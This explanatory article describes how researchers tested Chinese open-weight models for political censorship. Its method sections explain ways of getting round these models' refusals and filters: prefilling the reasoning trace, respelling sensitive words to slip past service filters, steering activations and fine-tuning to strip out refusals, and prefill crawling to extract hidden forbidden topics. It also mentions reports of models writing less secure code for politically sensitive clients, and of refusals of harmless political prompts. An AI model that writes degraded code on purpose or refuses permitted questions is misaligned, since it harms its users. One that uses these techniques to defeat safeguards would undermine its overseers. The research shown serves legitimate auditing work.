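# How Outsiders Found Censorship and Politically Conditioned Behavior in Chinese Open-Weight Models

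## Open weights, Chinese content rules and the many-eyes argument

Chinese companies publish many of the world's most widely used language models in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known publishers are DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models. Since early 2025, outside researchers and security firms have tested downloaded copies for political censorship, in the form of refusals and false answers that follow the Chinese state's positions. Some testers also report that a model writes less secure code when the request names a politically sensitive client, but there is much less evidence for this. Judging either kind of finding requires knowing what a company releases when it publishes a model, what Chinese rules require of that company, and why people expect publication to expose faults.

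### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to compute the next piece of text from the text so far. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers. After that, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model out of the developer's sight and adapt it to new uses. The developer cannot really take it back either, since copies would stay online, as Transpacifica noted in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

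An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the company usually keeps the training data, the pipelines that prepared the data and the training code. Outsiders therefore have all the weights that produce a refusal, but no record of the examples or instructions that caused it.

Developers train these models in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue a document but has no settled way of answering a question, so developers use post-training to give it one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which developers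 fine-tune the model on prompts paired with the answers they want and then apply reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

DeepSeek-R1 drew the world's attention to Chinese open weights when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Political refusals might have entered at several points in its training. The team started with V3-Base, fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included general-purpose data reused from the earlier chat model DeepSeek-V3, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. In that last round, a separate safety model scored some of the answers. The team had trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses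 labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to "predefined safety guidelines", which DeepSeek did not spell out in its description of the model. The team scored helpfulness on the final answer only, but scored safety on the whole response, including the reasoning.

This account does not show that the safety labels covered politics. Refusals could come from those labels, the reused V3 data, gaps in the pretraining text, or some mixture, and an outsider cannot tell which from the weights alone.

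A few more terms come up in nearly every test of these models. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. R1's training rewarded it for placing the trace between a pair of fixed markers, so a tester can easily separate the trace from the answer. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request, for instance that the model is a coding assistant for a certain firm. People who run a downloaded model write their own system prompt or leave it out.

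A distilled model is one trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. DeepSeek published several small distilled models alongside R1, so a result reported for "DeepSeek-R1" may come from a much smaller model. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, so that people don't have to read thousands of them. When Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to choose the better of two responses, they queried it four times and randomized the order of the responses, because a judge can favor a response based on its position in the prompt.

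Qwen is a family of models that matters here mostly because it is so widely used. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that, according to a Stanford analysis, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the same month, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models there were based on a Chinese model. Current flagship Chinese models carry Apache 2.0 or MIT licenses, which put almost no limits on modification or redistribution. Singapore's Sea-Lion builds on Qwen, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, on DeepSeek V3. Behavior from the original post-training may persist in such products, under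 another company's name.

The supply of new open weights has become less certain. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights.

### What Chinese rules require

The main regulation is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies, and it took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bars "fake and harmful information" and calls for effective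 measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The political and accuracy requirements conflict on some questions of Chinese history, and Article 4 contains no rule for deciding which takes priority.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Under Article 17, providers of services able to shape public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state.

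Article 2 applies the Measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts a model offered through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests) as a service. The Measures do not mention published weights.

On a plain reading, a laboratory that only uploaded files to a foreign website would fall under the exclusion, while a Chinese firm that put the same files behind a public chatbot would owe every duty in the Measures. DeepSeek and Alibaba run public services in China and also upload weights for everyone. The text leaves open whether Article 4 governs the uploaded copy as well as the hosted one. The developers could in principle train one version for the Chinese service and another for download, at extra cost.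 Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes Chinese regulation as especially well developed for domestically hosted services, but observes that the models nonetheless have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release". Evidence that refusals persist in downloaded copies fits his description. The standards body has since begun drafting rules for the release and reuse of open models, so the gap may close.

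That standards body is TC260, a technical committee under the Cyberspace Administration, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. It has turned Article 4's broad phrases into a test with pass marks. When R1 came out, the current version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which requires providers to assess their models and submit the report when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654, followed in November 2025. Both documents give the same figures.

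| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 for each checking method | At least 90% of outputs free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions, many about China | 300 | At most 5% refused |

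With a sample of 300, a model may answer no more than 15 questions it should refuse and refuse no more than 15 it should answer. The first risks listed are violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion or harming the image of the state. Each of these needs at least 50 questions in the content bank and 20 in the refusal bank. Developers are to update the refusal questions every month.

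The questions in the third row must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other themes, and the model has to answer most of them. A developer therefore cannot pass by having the model decline whenever China comes up. The content test then checks whether the model's answers carry any of the listed risks. A developer preparing for both tests has a reason to train in acceptable answers as well as refusals, which may be part of why outsiders find stock replies and distortions alongside plain refusals.

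The standards also give developers a reason to build the behavior into the model, even though adding a filter might seem simpler. Both define model-generated content as original output that comes directly from the model without other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards can't improve a score based on that output. The 2024 text lists the duty to refuse extreme questions among the measures for serving users. The State Administration for Market Regulation moved that duty into the chapter on the model itself and included safety fine-tuning among the measures developers may adopt.

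The requirements are not all equally binding. The 2024 document makes the pass marks mandatory but only recommends the sizes of the question banks. The 2025 standard puts the 90 percent rule and the duty to refuse in its main text, but the 95 and 5 percent figures in an appendix marked "for Reference". In practice, companies take the testing seriously. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the approvals started out as licenses and have become more like registration, but that most of the compliance work still goes into political and social content. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are listed among the organizations that drafted the 2025 standard, so they know the test well and have a motive to train refusals into their models. But this does not show that the test caused any particular refusal in R1 or Qwen, and a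 company might also train its models to be more cautious than the standard requires.

### The many-eyes argument

Defenders of open release often borrow a claim from open-source software, that many outsiders will find a published system's faults and get them fixed. The best-known version comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in a late-1990s essay about Linux that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

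The claim is really a chain of five links. Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days in leap years.

1. **Access.** A user can download the source code.
2. **Discovery.** She notices a wrong date and traces it to a line of the code.
3. **Confirmation.** She posts the steps, and strangers who follow them get the same wrong date.
4. **Repair.** Someone rewrites the line.
5. **Adoption.** The program's maintainer accepts the change, and everyone's next update carries it.

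Most ordinary users benefit only if the maintainer adopts the rewritten line. Otherwise they keep missing appointments, even if many programmers know the cause.

Open weights give outsiders access to the models, but Webster notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Many testers will therefore use a smaller distilled model or rent the full one from a hosting company, and either choice makes it less certain exactly what they tested.

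Discovery works differently with weights because nobody can read them line by line. A programmer can follow the instructions in a source file, but R1's files contain hundreds of billions of numbers, and no single number encodes a rule about Tiananmen Square. The readable parts, such as the configuration files that revealed Rakuten's base model, describe how the model is built but not the views it expresses. Investigators have to run the model and watch what it does, or measure the computation inside it while it runs. Their findings are limited by the prompts they try, so a fault triggered by one particular phrase can stay hidden until somebody tries that phrase.

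Published weights do, however, make findings easier to confirm. A company can change a hosted model overnight and make an earlier finding impossible to check. A downloaded copy stays the same, so a second team can run the same prompts on the same weights years later. The two teams may still get different answers, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Since one striking reply proves little, careful testers repeat each prompt many times and report how often each kind of answer appears.

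Repairing an open-weight model means training it further or changing its weights in some other way. Guo and colleagues warn that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that undo its safety protections, and people can also use this openness to train away political refusals. They cannot remove the cause and rebuild the model, as a programmer would with software, because the company did not release the original data and code. They have to train over the old behavior and then check that nothing else has changed.

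The analogy with software is weakest where it assumes that developers will adopt fixes. The maintainer of a calendar program wants leap years to work, but a Chinese developer may regard a refusal about Tiananmen as a legal duty, and removing it could put the model below the 95 percent mark on its next assessment. An outsider can publish a corrected copy without asking anyone, and users who hear of it can switch, but everyone who downloads the official release still gets the original behavior.

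## Telling refusals in the model from filters around it

A refusal in DeepSeek's app can come from the model itself or from software that the company runs around it. Anyone who builds on the published weights needs to know which, because a download includes the model's trained behavior but not the company's filters.

To tell whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter around it, testers put the same question to the app, the developer's API and a copy on their own machine. The app adds the most to the model: a hidden system prompt, often a web search, and perhaps a service filter, which is a check outside the model that blocks or deletes text. An API request bypasses the app but still runs on the company's servers, where the company can reject it. On a local copy, the tester controls any system prompt, search or filter. If a local copy with no filter refuses, the refusal comes from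 the weights, which is called in-weights censorship. If the local copy answers a question that the app blocks, something in the service caused the block.

The comparison works only if the tester uses the same version of the model each time. SpeechMap, a public platform that puts a fixed set of sensitive questions to many models, has data on two versions of DeepSeek-V3. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), the V3-0324 update was more evasive than the original. Someone who compared the original download with an app running the update could easily mistake the effect of the new training for a filter.

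### An early local test of Qwen 2

Leonard Lin, a developer of Japanese-language models, tested a local copy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct in June 2024, half a year before R1 came out, to see whether Qwen 2 was a suitable base for fine-tuning. For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, he had ChatGPT and Claude suggest questions that Chinese censors might object to. He tried them by hand and kept about 95 that the model reliably refused in English. These covered the Tiananmen Square massacre and lesser-known protests, the Uyghurs, civil rights, and ways around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. The refusals came from the weights, because the test didn't use Alibaba's servers.

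Lin then had Claude translate the questions into Chinese, and the model refused over 80 percent fewer of them. Its answers were often worse than refusals. It always refused an English question about detention camps for Uyghurs, but in Chinese it called the camps a complete lie by people with bad intentions. It also refused an English question about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim whose case came to light in rural China in 2022. In Chinese, it answered with an unrelated story about a woman who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. A tester who counted only refusals would have judged the model more open in Chinese.

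Small changes in wording also changed the model's answers. When Lin asked about Taiwan's political status, the model replied that Taiwan "has never been a country". When he wrote "Tell me about Taiwan", it described a self-governed entity with a complex status. Repeated attempts at the same question about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang produced two different defenses of government policy and a refusal.

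The gap between languages comes partly from how Lin chose his questions. He kept the ones that the model refused in English, which guaranteed an English refusal rate near 100 percent and excluded any question that it refused only in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports the opposite pattern in a later test of a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, which complied readily in English but answered only about half the sensitive requests in Chinese.

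Lin released a modified copy that refused far less often, and also found that the Dolphin models showed little or no sign of the Chinese refusals. Other developers had built Dolphin on Qwen 2's base version, the model as it stood before Alibaba's post-training. This points to Alibaba's post-training as the source of the refusals, though Dolphin's own training could have hidden something the base model had already learned.

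### How R1dacted collected 10,030 censored prompts

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied R1 on a much larger scale, using prompts that R1 censored but other models would answer. A public set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of them. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful, and their Chinese subject matter was incidental.

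The team therefore built its own set:

1. They took 1,965 articles from an archive kept by China Digital Times, a bilingual news organization that preserves material deleted from the Chinese internet, and used them to define 96 categories of sensitive topic.
2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics. The team also searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for clearly worded English questions about them.
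3. They dropped every prompt that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe.
4. They gave the remaining prompts to R1 and kept those that it censored.

About 10,030 prompts survived. Reddit supplied 45.1 percent of them, Twitter 44.6 percent and GPT-4o the rest.

R1's censored replies took two forms, both with an empty reasoning trace (thought suppression). In what the team called Type 1, R1 gave a stock answer favorable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. In Type 2, R1 openly refused. Type 1 made up 97.3 percent of the cases, so a search for apologies and refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

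International affairs involving China formed the largest category, and Taiwan and the Communist Party were also common. Tiananmen Square was the most common historical event, and Xi Jinping the most common individual. These counts partly reflect what people on Reddit and Twitter ask about. To compare topics more fairly, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 percent in 86. The Great Leap Forward, at 66.67 percent, and the Dalai Lama, at 76.67 percent, were among the least censored topics.

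The paper identifies Microsoft's Azure cloud as the host for DeepSeek-V3 but does not say who hosted R1. A filter could therefore have been involved, but other results make that unlikely. The team put the deleted articles into English and asked R1 to summarize or translate them, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. R1 did so with no sign of censorship, even though the texts contained many words that a keyword filter would have caught.

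In the other experiment, the team started R1's reasoning trace with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary. R1 then answered 97.86 percent of the 10,030 prompts. A filter would have had more to block than before, because the prompt still contained the sensitive question and the reply now discussed it at length. The added words affected only how the model continued its own text, so the result is strong evidence that the censorship came from the weights.

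### Why these prompts cannot give a fair rate

The team also gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3. It showed Type 1 censorship on 1,296 of them (12.92 percent) and Type 2 on 48 (0.48 percent). Most of the outright refusals concerned Tiananmen Square. Because of how the team picked the prompts, these results can't be read as a censorship rate of 100 percent for R1 against 13.4 percent for V3.

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 political questions. R1 censors 100 of them, and V3 censors 13 of those 100 plus another 120 that R1 answers. V3 censors more of the full list, 133 questions to R1's 100. But if the tester keeps only the questions that R1 censored, R1 scores 100 percent and V3 scores 13 percent. The V3 figure in *R1dacted* is the share of R1's censored prompts that V3 also censors, so it leaves out any prompts that only V3 would censor.

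Chance adds to the distortion. If R1 censors a question on half of its attempts, a single screening run has an even chance of including that question, which then counts as fully censored for R1. The screening doesn't inflate V3's count in this way.

The set cannot give a general censorship rate for R1 either, because the paper does not report how many of the Reddit and Twitter questions R1 answered. A rough estimate is possible for the machine-written questions. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of them, and about 1,033 are in the final set (10.3 percent of it), so R1 must have censored at least about 89 percent of the questions GPT-4o wrote. The test with 30 questions per category, which also had a known number of questions, gave very high rates too. Both results describe R1's behavior on topics from China's own list of deleted articles, which differ greatly from the mix of questions an ordinary user asks.

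### Distilled models and a stricter web chat

DeepSeek's six distilled models censored far less than R1, so a tester who used one in place of the full R1 would have found almost no censorship. Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 prompts through each distilled model on their own hardware. The share of censored replies ranged from 0.15 percent, for the largest model based on Llama, to 0.30 percent, for the largest based on Qwen, or between 15 and 30 prompts per model. The models usually wrote some reasoning before they refused, and most of the questions they refused concerned Tiananmen.

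The low numbers could mean that distillation weakens censorship, or that DeepSeek's training examples contained little of it. To find out, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples mixed with a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 stock answers in the mix, the new model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82 percent of its answers, or 98.5 percent when the team replaced R1's stock answers with one fixed refusal.

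Scores on math and science tests mostly held up, but the censorship spread to other political topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Distillation can therefore pass on censorship very efficiently, so DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 distillation examples probably contained very little of it.

The team also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The local copy clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, while Alibaba's web chat with the same model was much stricter, which suggests that the service added the extra restrictions. However, the paper gives no count for the web chat, and its authors could not see how the service made its decisions. A hidden system prompt might have contributed as well as a filter.

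### Catching the filters at work

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek's and Qwen's, in March 2025. They asked every question five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. To see more of what the services do, they decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers.

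The traffic showed where each block happened. When DeepSeek's service rejected a question at the start, the server sent a code that gave a content filter as the reason for stopping. The user saw no warning and could not have told the block from a refusal by the model. Other filters acted on the answer. In reply to "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 questions at least once, and Qwen's blocked 62, counting the three language versions of each question separately.

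The model's own refusals reached the browser as ordinary finished replies, without an error code. DeepSeek's service sent 36 of these, all with the same wording, which began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." One of the distilled models in *R1dacted* gave the same reply when run on the team's hardware. DeepSeek's app therefore not only blocks some content with filters but also delivers a trained refusal that exists in downloadable weights.

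Ablove and colleagues also found that filters on questions were more consistent over repeated runs than filters on answers. DeepSeek and Qwen blocked the same questions at the input stage every time. Across the five services, 349 questions had an answer blocked at least once, but only 29 had one blocked in all five runs. This is probably because the model words its answer differently each time and doesn't always use a term that the filter catches.

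The team got past every input filter by respelling sensitive words, and past every output filter by asking the model to abbreviate or misspell them in its answer. The models understood the altered questions and replied. Filters that match text would fail this way. Chinese companies keep keyword lists for such filters, and the think tank CEIAS reports in *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* that they must maintain at least 10,000 keywords.

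### An audit through DeepSeek's API

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's official API in February and March 2025. They too started from the China Digital Times archive, taking 646 topics that were each linked to at least one deleted article. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and global warming, and left "in China" out of the request.

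R1 gave no answer for 12 of the 646 topics. For four, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned an empty reply. The error came from the service, since a model writes text and does not reject web requests. The source of the empty replies is less certain, because a filter, a server fault or the model itself could have produced them.

Qwen's web service has a similar error. Ablove and colleagues found that when the service rejected a question to Qwen2.5-Max, the server returned an error reporting a failed data inspection at the "input" stage. Such errors are hard to classify in surveys that grade answers. According to Colville in *China Chatbot 20*, SpeechMap's report of May 1, 2025, sorted replies into open answers, evasions and refusals. A blocked request fits none of these, because the model may never have received the question. Outsiders cannot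 run Qwen2.5-Max locally to see how it would have answered, because Alibaba did not publish its weights.

For the other 634 topics, Qiu and colleagues compared R1's reasoning trace with its final answer. They counted how many of the topic's words appeared in each and divided the answer's count by the trace's. For 72 topics, or 11.1 percent of the 646, the score was zero, meaning that the trace used words from the topic and the answer used none. None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero. Legal institutions, politics and historical events had the highest rates. The zero scores suggest that R1 changed the subject, but the measure is crude because an answer can discuss an event properly without repeating the prompt's words.

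The team then tried to work out what R1 would have written if nothing had intervened. They gave each reasoning trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the "expected" answer. R1's answers were less likely than V3's to include words such as "objective", "transparency" and "government". On broad topics, they were more likely to include "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

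This comparison is weaker evidence than the word counts. It relies on the assumption that R1's reasoning goes to a separate base model, but DeepSeek's paper describes a single model that writes the trace and then the answer. V3 is a different model and is itself censored, so its replies are a poor substitute for those of an uncensored R1. V3 may also have copied words like "objective" from the trace it was given, which was full of notes on how to answer. "Innovation" and "enhance" are common in business writing too, so they are weak evidence of propaganda.

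The audit's results also seem to conflict with those in *R1dacted*. In that paper, R1 censored 99.57 percent of the prompts after translation into Chinese, nearly always with a stock answer and an empty trace. In the audit, which used the API, R1 wrote a trace for all 634 topics that got a reply. Qiu and colleagues wrongly attributed the difference to stricter moderation in distilled models, which they believed the other team had tested. The high figures came from R1 itself, and the distilled models censored almost nothing.

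Other explanations fit better. *R1dacted* used prompts that R1 had already censored in English, while the audit included every topic on its list. The audit also asked for comments instead of posing direct questions, and R1 was far less restrictive when given a task. DeepSeek's API might also start the reasoning trace for the model, which was enough to get most answers in the other team's experiment. Running the audit's prompts on a downloaded copy of R1, with and without the pre-started trace, would separate these possibilities.

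### What each method can locate

| Method | What it can locate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| App, screen only | A filter, if an answer appears and then vanishes | Whether the model or a filter produced a plain refusal |
| App with decrypted traffic | The stage at which a filter acted | What the model would have said to a question blocked at the start |
| Developer's API | Blocks that return an error, and gaps between trace and answer | The cause of empty replies, and any hidden instructions or processing |
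| Copy on another company's servers | Censorship that persists without the developer's own filters | Effects of the new host's filters and settings |
| Local copy | In-weights censorship | What the official service adds, and which training examples caused the behavior |

Researchers could have carried out the API audit and the study of chat traffic on a fully closed model, as the results for Qwen2.5-Max show. They had to download models to get Lin's refusals, the counts for the distilled models and the local half of the QwQ comparison. The Taiwan experiment also required a download, since it altered a model's weights to see how much censorship a few examples could produce. The V3 figures depended on open weights too, since Microsoft could host that model independently only because DeepSeek had published it.

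## Mapping forbidden topics and reading the trace before a refusal

A fixed list of questions can reveal only the refusals that somebody thought to look for. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead got the topics from the model they were testing. Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, is modeled on a web crawler, which follows links from one page to the next.

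### How the crawler works

The crawler begins with a single generic phrase, "a sensitive topic", and repeats four steps:

1. It supplies the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model carries on by listing topics it avoids. It keeps the first ten.
2. It discards duplicates. To do so, it translates Chinese terms into English and compares them with earlier terms using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for phrases with similar meanings.
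3. It checks whether the model really refuses. The model writes six requests for help with each remaining term, and the crawler then submits those requests in the ordinary way. A term counts as refused if the model declines to write or answer at least half of them.
4. It adds the refused terms to its pool and picks one at random to start the next round.

The third step is needed because a model made to continue a list of forbidden topics will name some even if it refuses none of them. After the crawl, an LLM judge groups the raw terms, which are messy, into topics. The terms from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for example, include "horses", a mistranslation of the Chinese for Trojan-horse software.

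To see how much the crawler misses, the team ran it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them, but the paper's counts by category add up to 30, which matches the reported recall (the share of known topics found) of 0.83. Asking Tulu directly what it refuses turned up 28 topics and took fewer prompts. The six topics that both methods missed were mostly innocuous, such as asking the model to share a dream.

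This validation is limited. Tulu readily names most of what it refuses, so the result doesn't show how well the crawler finds topics that a model won't name. Recall also doesn't measure how many topics on the crawler's list are mistakes.

The Tulu crawl had a budget of 1,000 prompts, which is small enough for an outside group to repeat on many models. Control over the start of the model's reply is a harder requirement to meet. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has that control, and Anthropic's API offered it for Claude, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

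### Which topics each model refused

Rager and colleagues then crawled a model they call DeepSeek-R1-70B. This is not the full R1 but the distilled model that DeepSeek made from Llama-3.3-70B. For comparison, they also crawled Llama-3.3-70B itself and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are some of the results:

| Topic | R1-70B, asked directly | R1-70B, crawled | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
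|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | Refusal found | Refusal found | Refusal found | Refusal found |
| Weapons and explosives | Refusal found | Refusal found | Refusal found | Refusal found |
| Academic dishonesty | Refusal found | Refusal found | None found | None found |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang | None found | Refusal found | None found | None found |
| Protests | None found | Refusal found | None found | None found |
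| China's political system | None found | Refusal found | None found | None found |

The models broadly agreed on crime and violence but not on China. R1-70B refused in every China-related category, while Llama and Claude answered in all of them. DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama, so the refusals about China almost certainly came from that fine-tuning. Rager and colleagues also report that asking R1-70B directly for its forbidden topics failed to bring out the China-related ones, which the crawler did find. They also crawled R1 1776, a decensored derivative from the search company Perplexity, and found refusals in a compressed copy.

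Models from outside China also refuse some political prompts. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 refuse political prompts that show negligible malicious intent. In the crawl, the raw terms for Llama-3.3 included the general phrase "politically sensitive topics", even though the model answered the requests about China.

Some of R1-70B's raw terms read like regulations. They include "social stability and public safety" and anything that could damage China's image and interests, which resembles the wording of Article 4 of the Interim Measures. DeepSeek may have trained the model on rules of this kind, or the model may have picked up the phrases from the terms of service of Chinese websites. Rager and colleagues say that the crawler can't distinguish a refusal the developer intended from one that spread by accident from other training.

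### What an empty reasoning trace indicates

Like the full R1, R1-70B often left its reasoning trace empty (thought suppression). To measure how closely empty traces were associated with refusals, Rager and colleagues examined 300 of its responses, balanced between refusals and other replies. The trace was empty in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. If the set held 150 of each kind, about 144 refusals and 96 other replies had empty traces.

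Some of those other replies were harmless answers of three sentences or fewer, and others were longer answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. Because the longer answers aren't refusals, they make thought suppression a less reliable sign of refusal, but they may still be censorship.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found many such answers in three distilled models based on Qwen. They used 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, including Lin's set, along with 513 harmful and 500 harmless ones. The smallest model skipped its reasoning on about 60 percent of the sensitive prompts, and the two larger ones on about 75 percent. None skipped it on more than about 5 percent of the harmful or harmless prompts.

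The models skipped their reasoning on nearly every sensitive prompt they refused. They also skipped it on another 33 to 44 percent of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, but gave answers without a refusal phrase. These answers often took the government's side. They tended to concern challenges to China's sovereignty, while the refusals were more often about historical events and criticism of leaders.

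These results don't show that an empty trace causes a refusal, since both could result from the model detecting a sensitive topic. To test this, Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 benign questions that R1-70B normally answered. It refused only three, including one about types of tea, which suggests that an empty trace alone is not enough to cause a refusal.

This test left out sensitive questions, where the trace may matter more. Naseh and colleagues wrote the start of R1's trace themselves, which got it to answer nearly all of the prompts it had censored. The words they added may have affected the answers in other ways too, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an empty trace either.

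Rager and colleagues also looked for an effect too small to change the reply. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. At the start of the answer, the team subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry", a common first word in R1-70B's refusals. The ratio of this gap after an empty trace to the gap after normal reasoning was 3.43 ± 1.21. They concluded that an empty trace pushes the model toward refusing even on benign questions. A weak push would fit with the three refusals out of 100.

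But the ratio doesn't show whether "Sorry" became more or less likely relative to "Okay". It would be 3.43 whether the gap rose from 1 to 3.43 or fell from −1 to −3.43. A negative gap is quite possible on questions that the model normally answers. The paper reports the ratio without the two gaps, so the logit test adds little until someone publishes them.

The high rates in both studies are hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, in which DeepSeek's distilled models censored almost nothing. The prompt format may explain much of the difference. DeepSeek has noticed that its models sometimes skip their reasoning, and it recommends a format that makes them reason. Cyberey and Evans used a format that let the models skip it. The distilled models in *R1dacted* usually reasoned, as they would under DeepSeek's recommended format. If *R1dacted* used that format, its low counts describe models that were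 made to reason, and DeepSeek's distillation examples may have contained more censorship than those counts suggest.

### Political refusal inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what happens inside it before it refuses. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers compare the activations for sensitive and ordinary prompts and look for a consistent difference between them, called a direction. They can then add or subtract this direction while the model runs to see whether its answers change, a technique called activation steering.

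Cyberey and Evans found a direction for thought suppression in the activations of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The further a prompt's activations lay along this direction, the more likely the model was to skip its reasoning. Pushing the activations further along it made skipping more likely, and pushing them the opposite way made the model reason. This is better causal evidence than the crawl could give about why the model skips its reasoning, but it doesn't show how the empty trace affects the answer.

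*Refusal Steering* (2025) applies a similar method to a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. Steering could remove the model's political refusals or make it refuse all political discussion. It worked only with small changes spread over several layers, so the refusals probably don't depend on any single point in the network.

A direction in a model's activations is easy to misread. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) demonstrated this with nine open-weight models. Frank trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls by their activations, and it was right every time. But in Qwen3-8B, probes also separated food from technology perfectly, and they succeeded even when Frank shuffled the labels at random. With only 48 examples and thousands of activation values for each, a probe can always find some pattern that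 fits.

In a stricter test, Frank trained the probe on five political topics and tried it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8 and 100 percent in the eight models he reports, compared with about 50 percent for shuffled labels. The models therefore have a general representation of political sensitivity. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has one too, with 99 percent accuracy, so a model can recognize a sensitive topic without censoring it.

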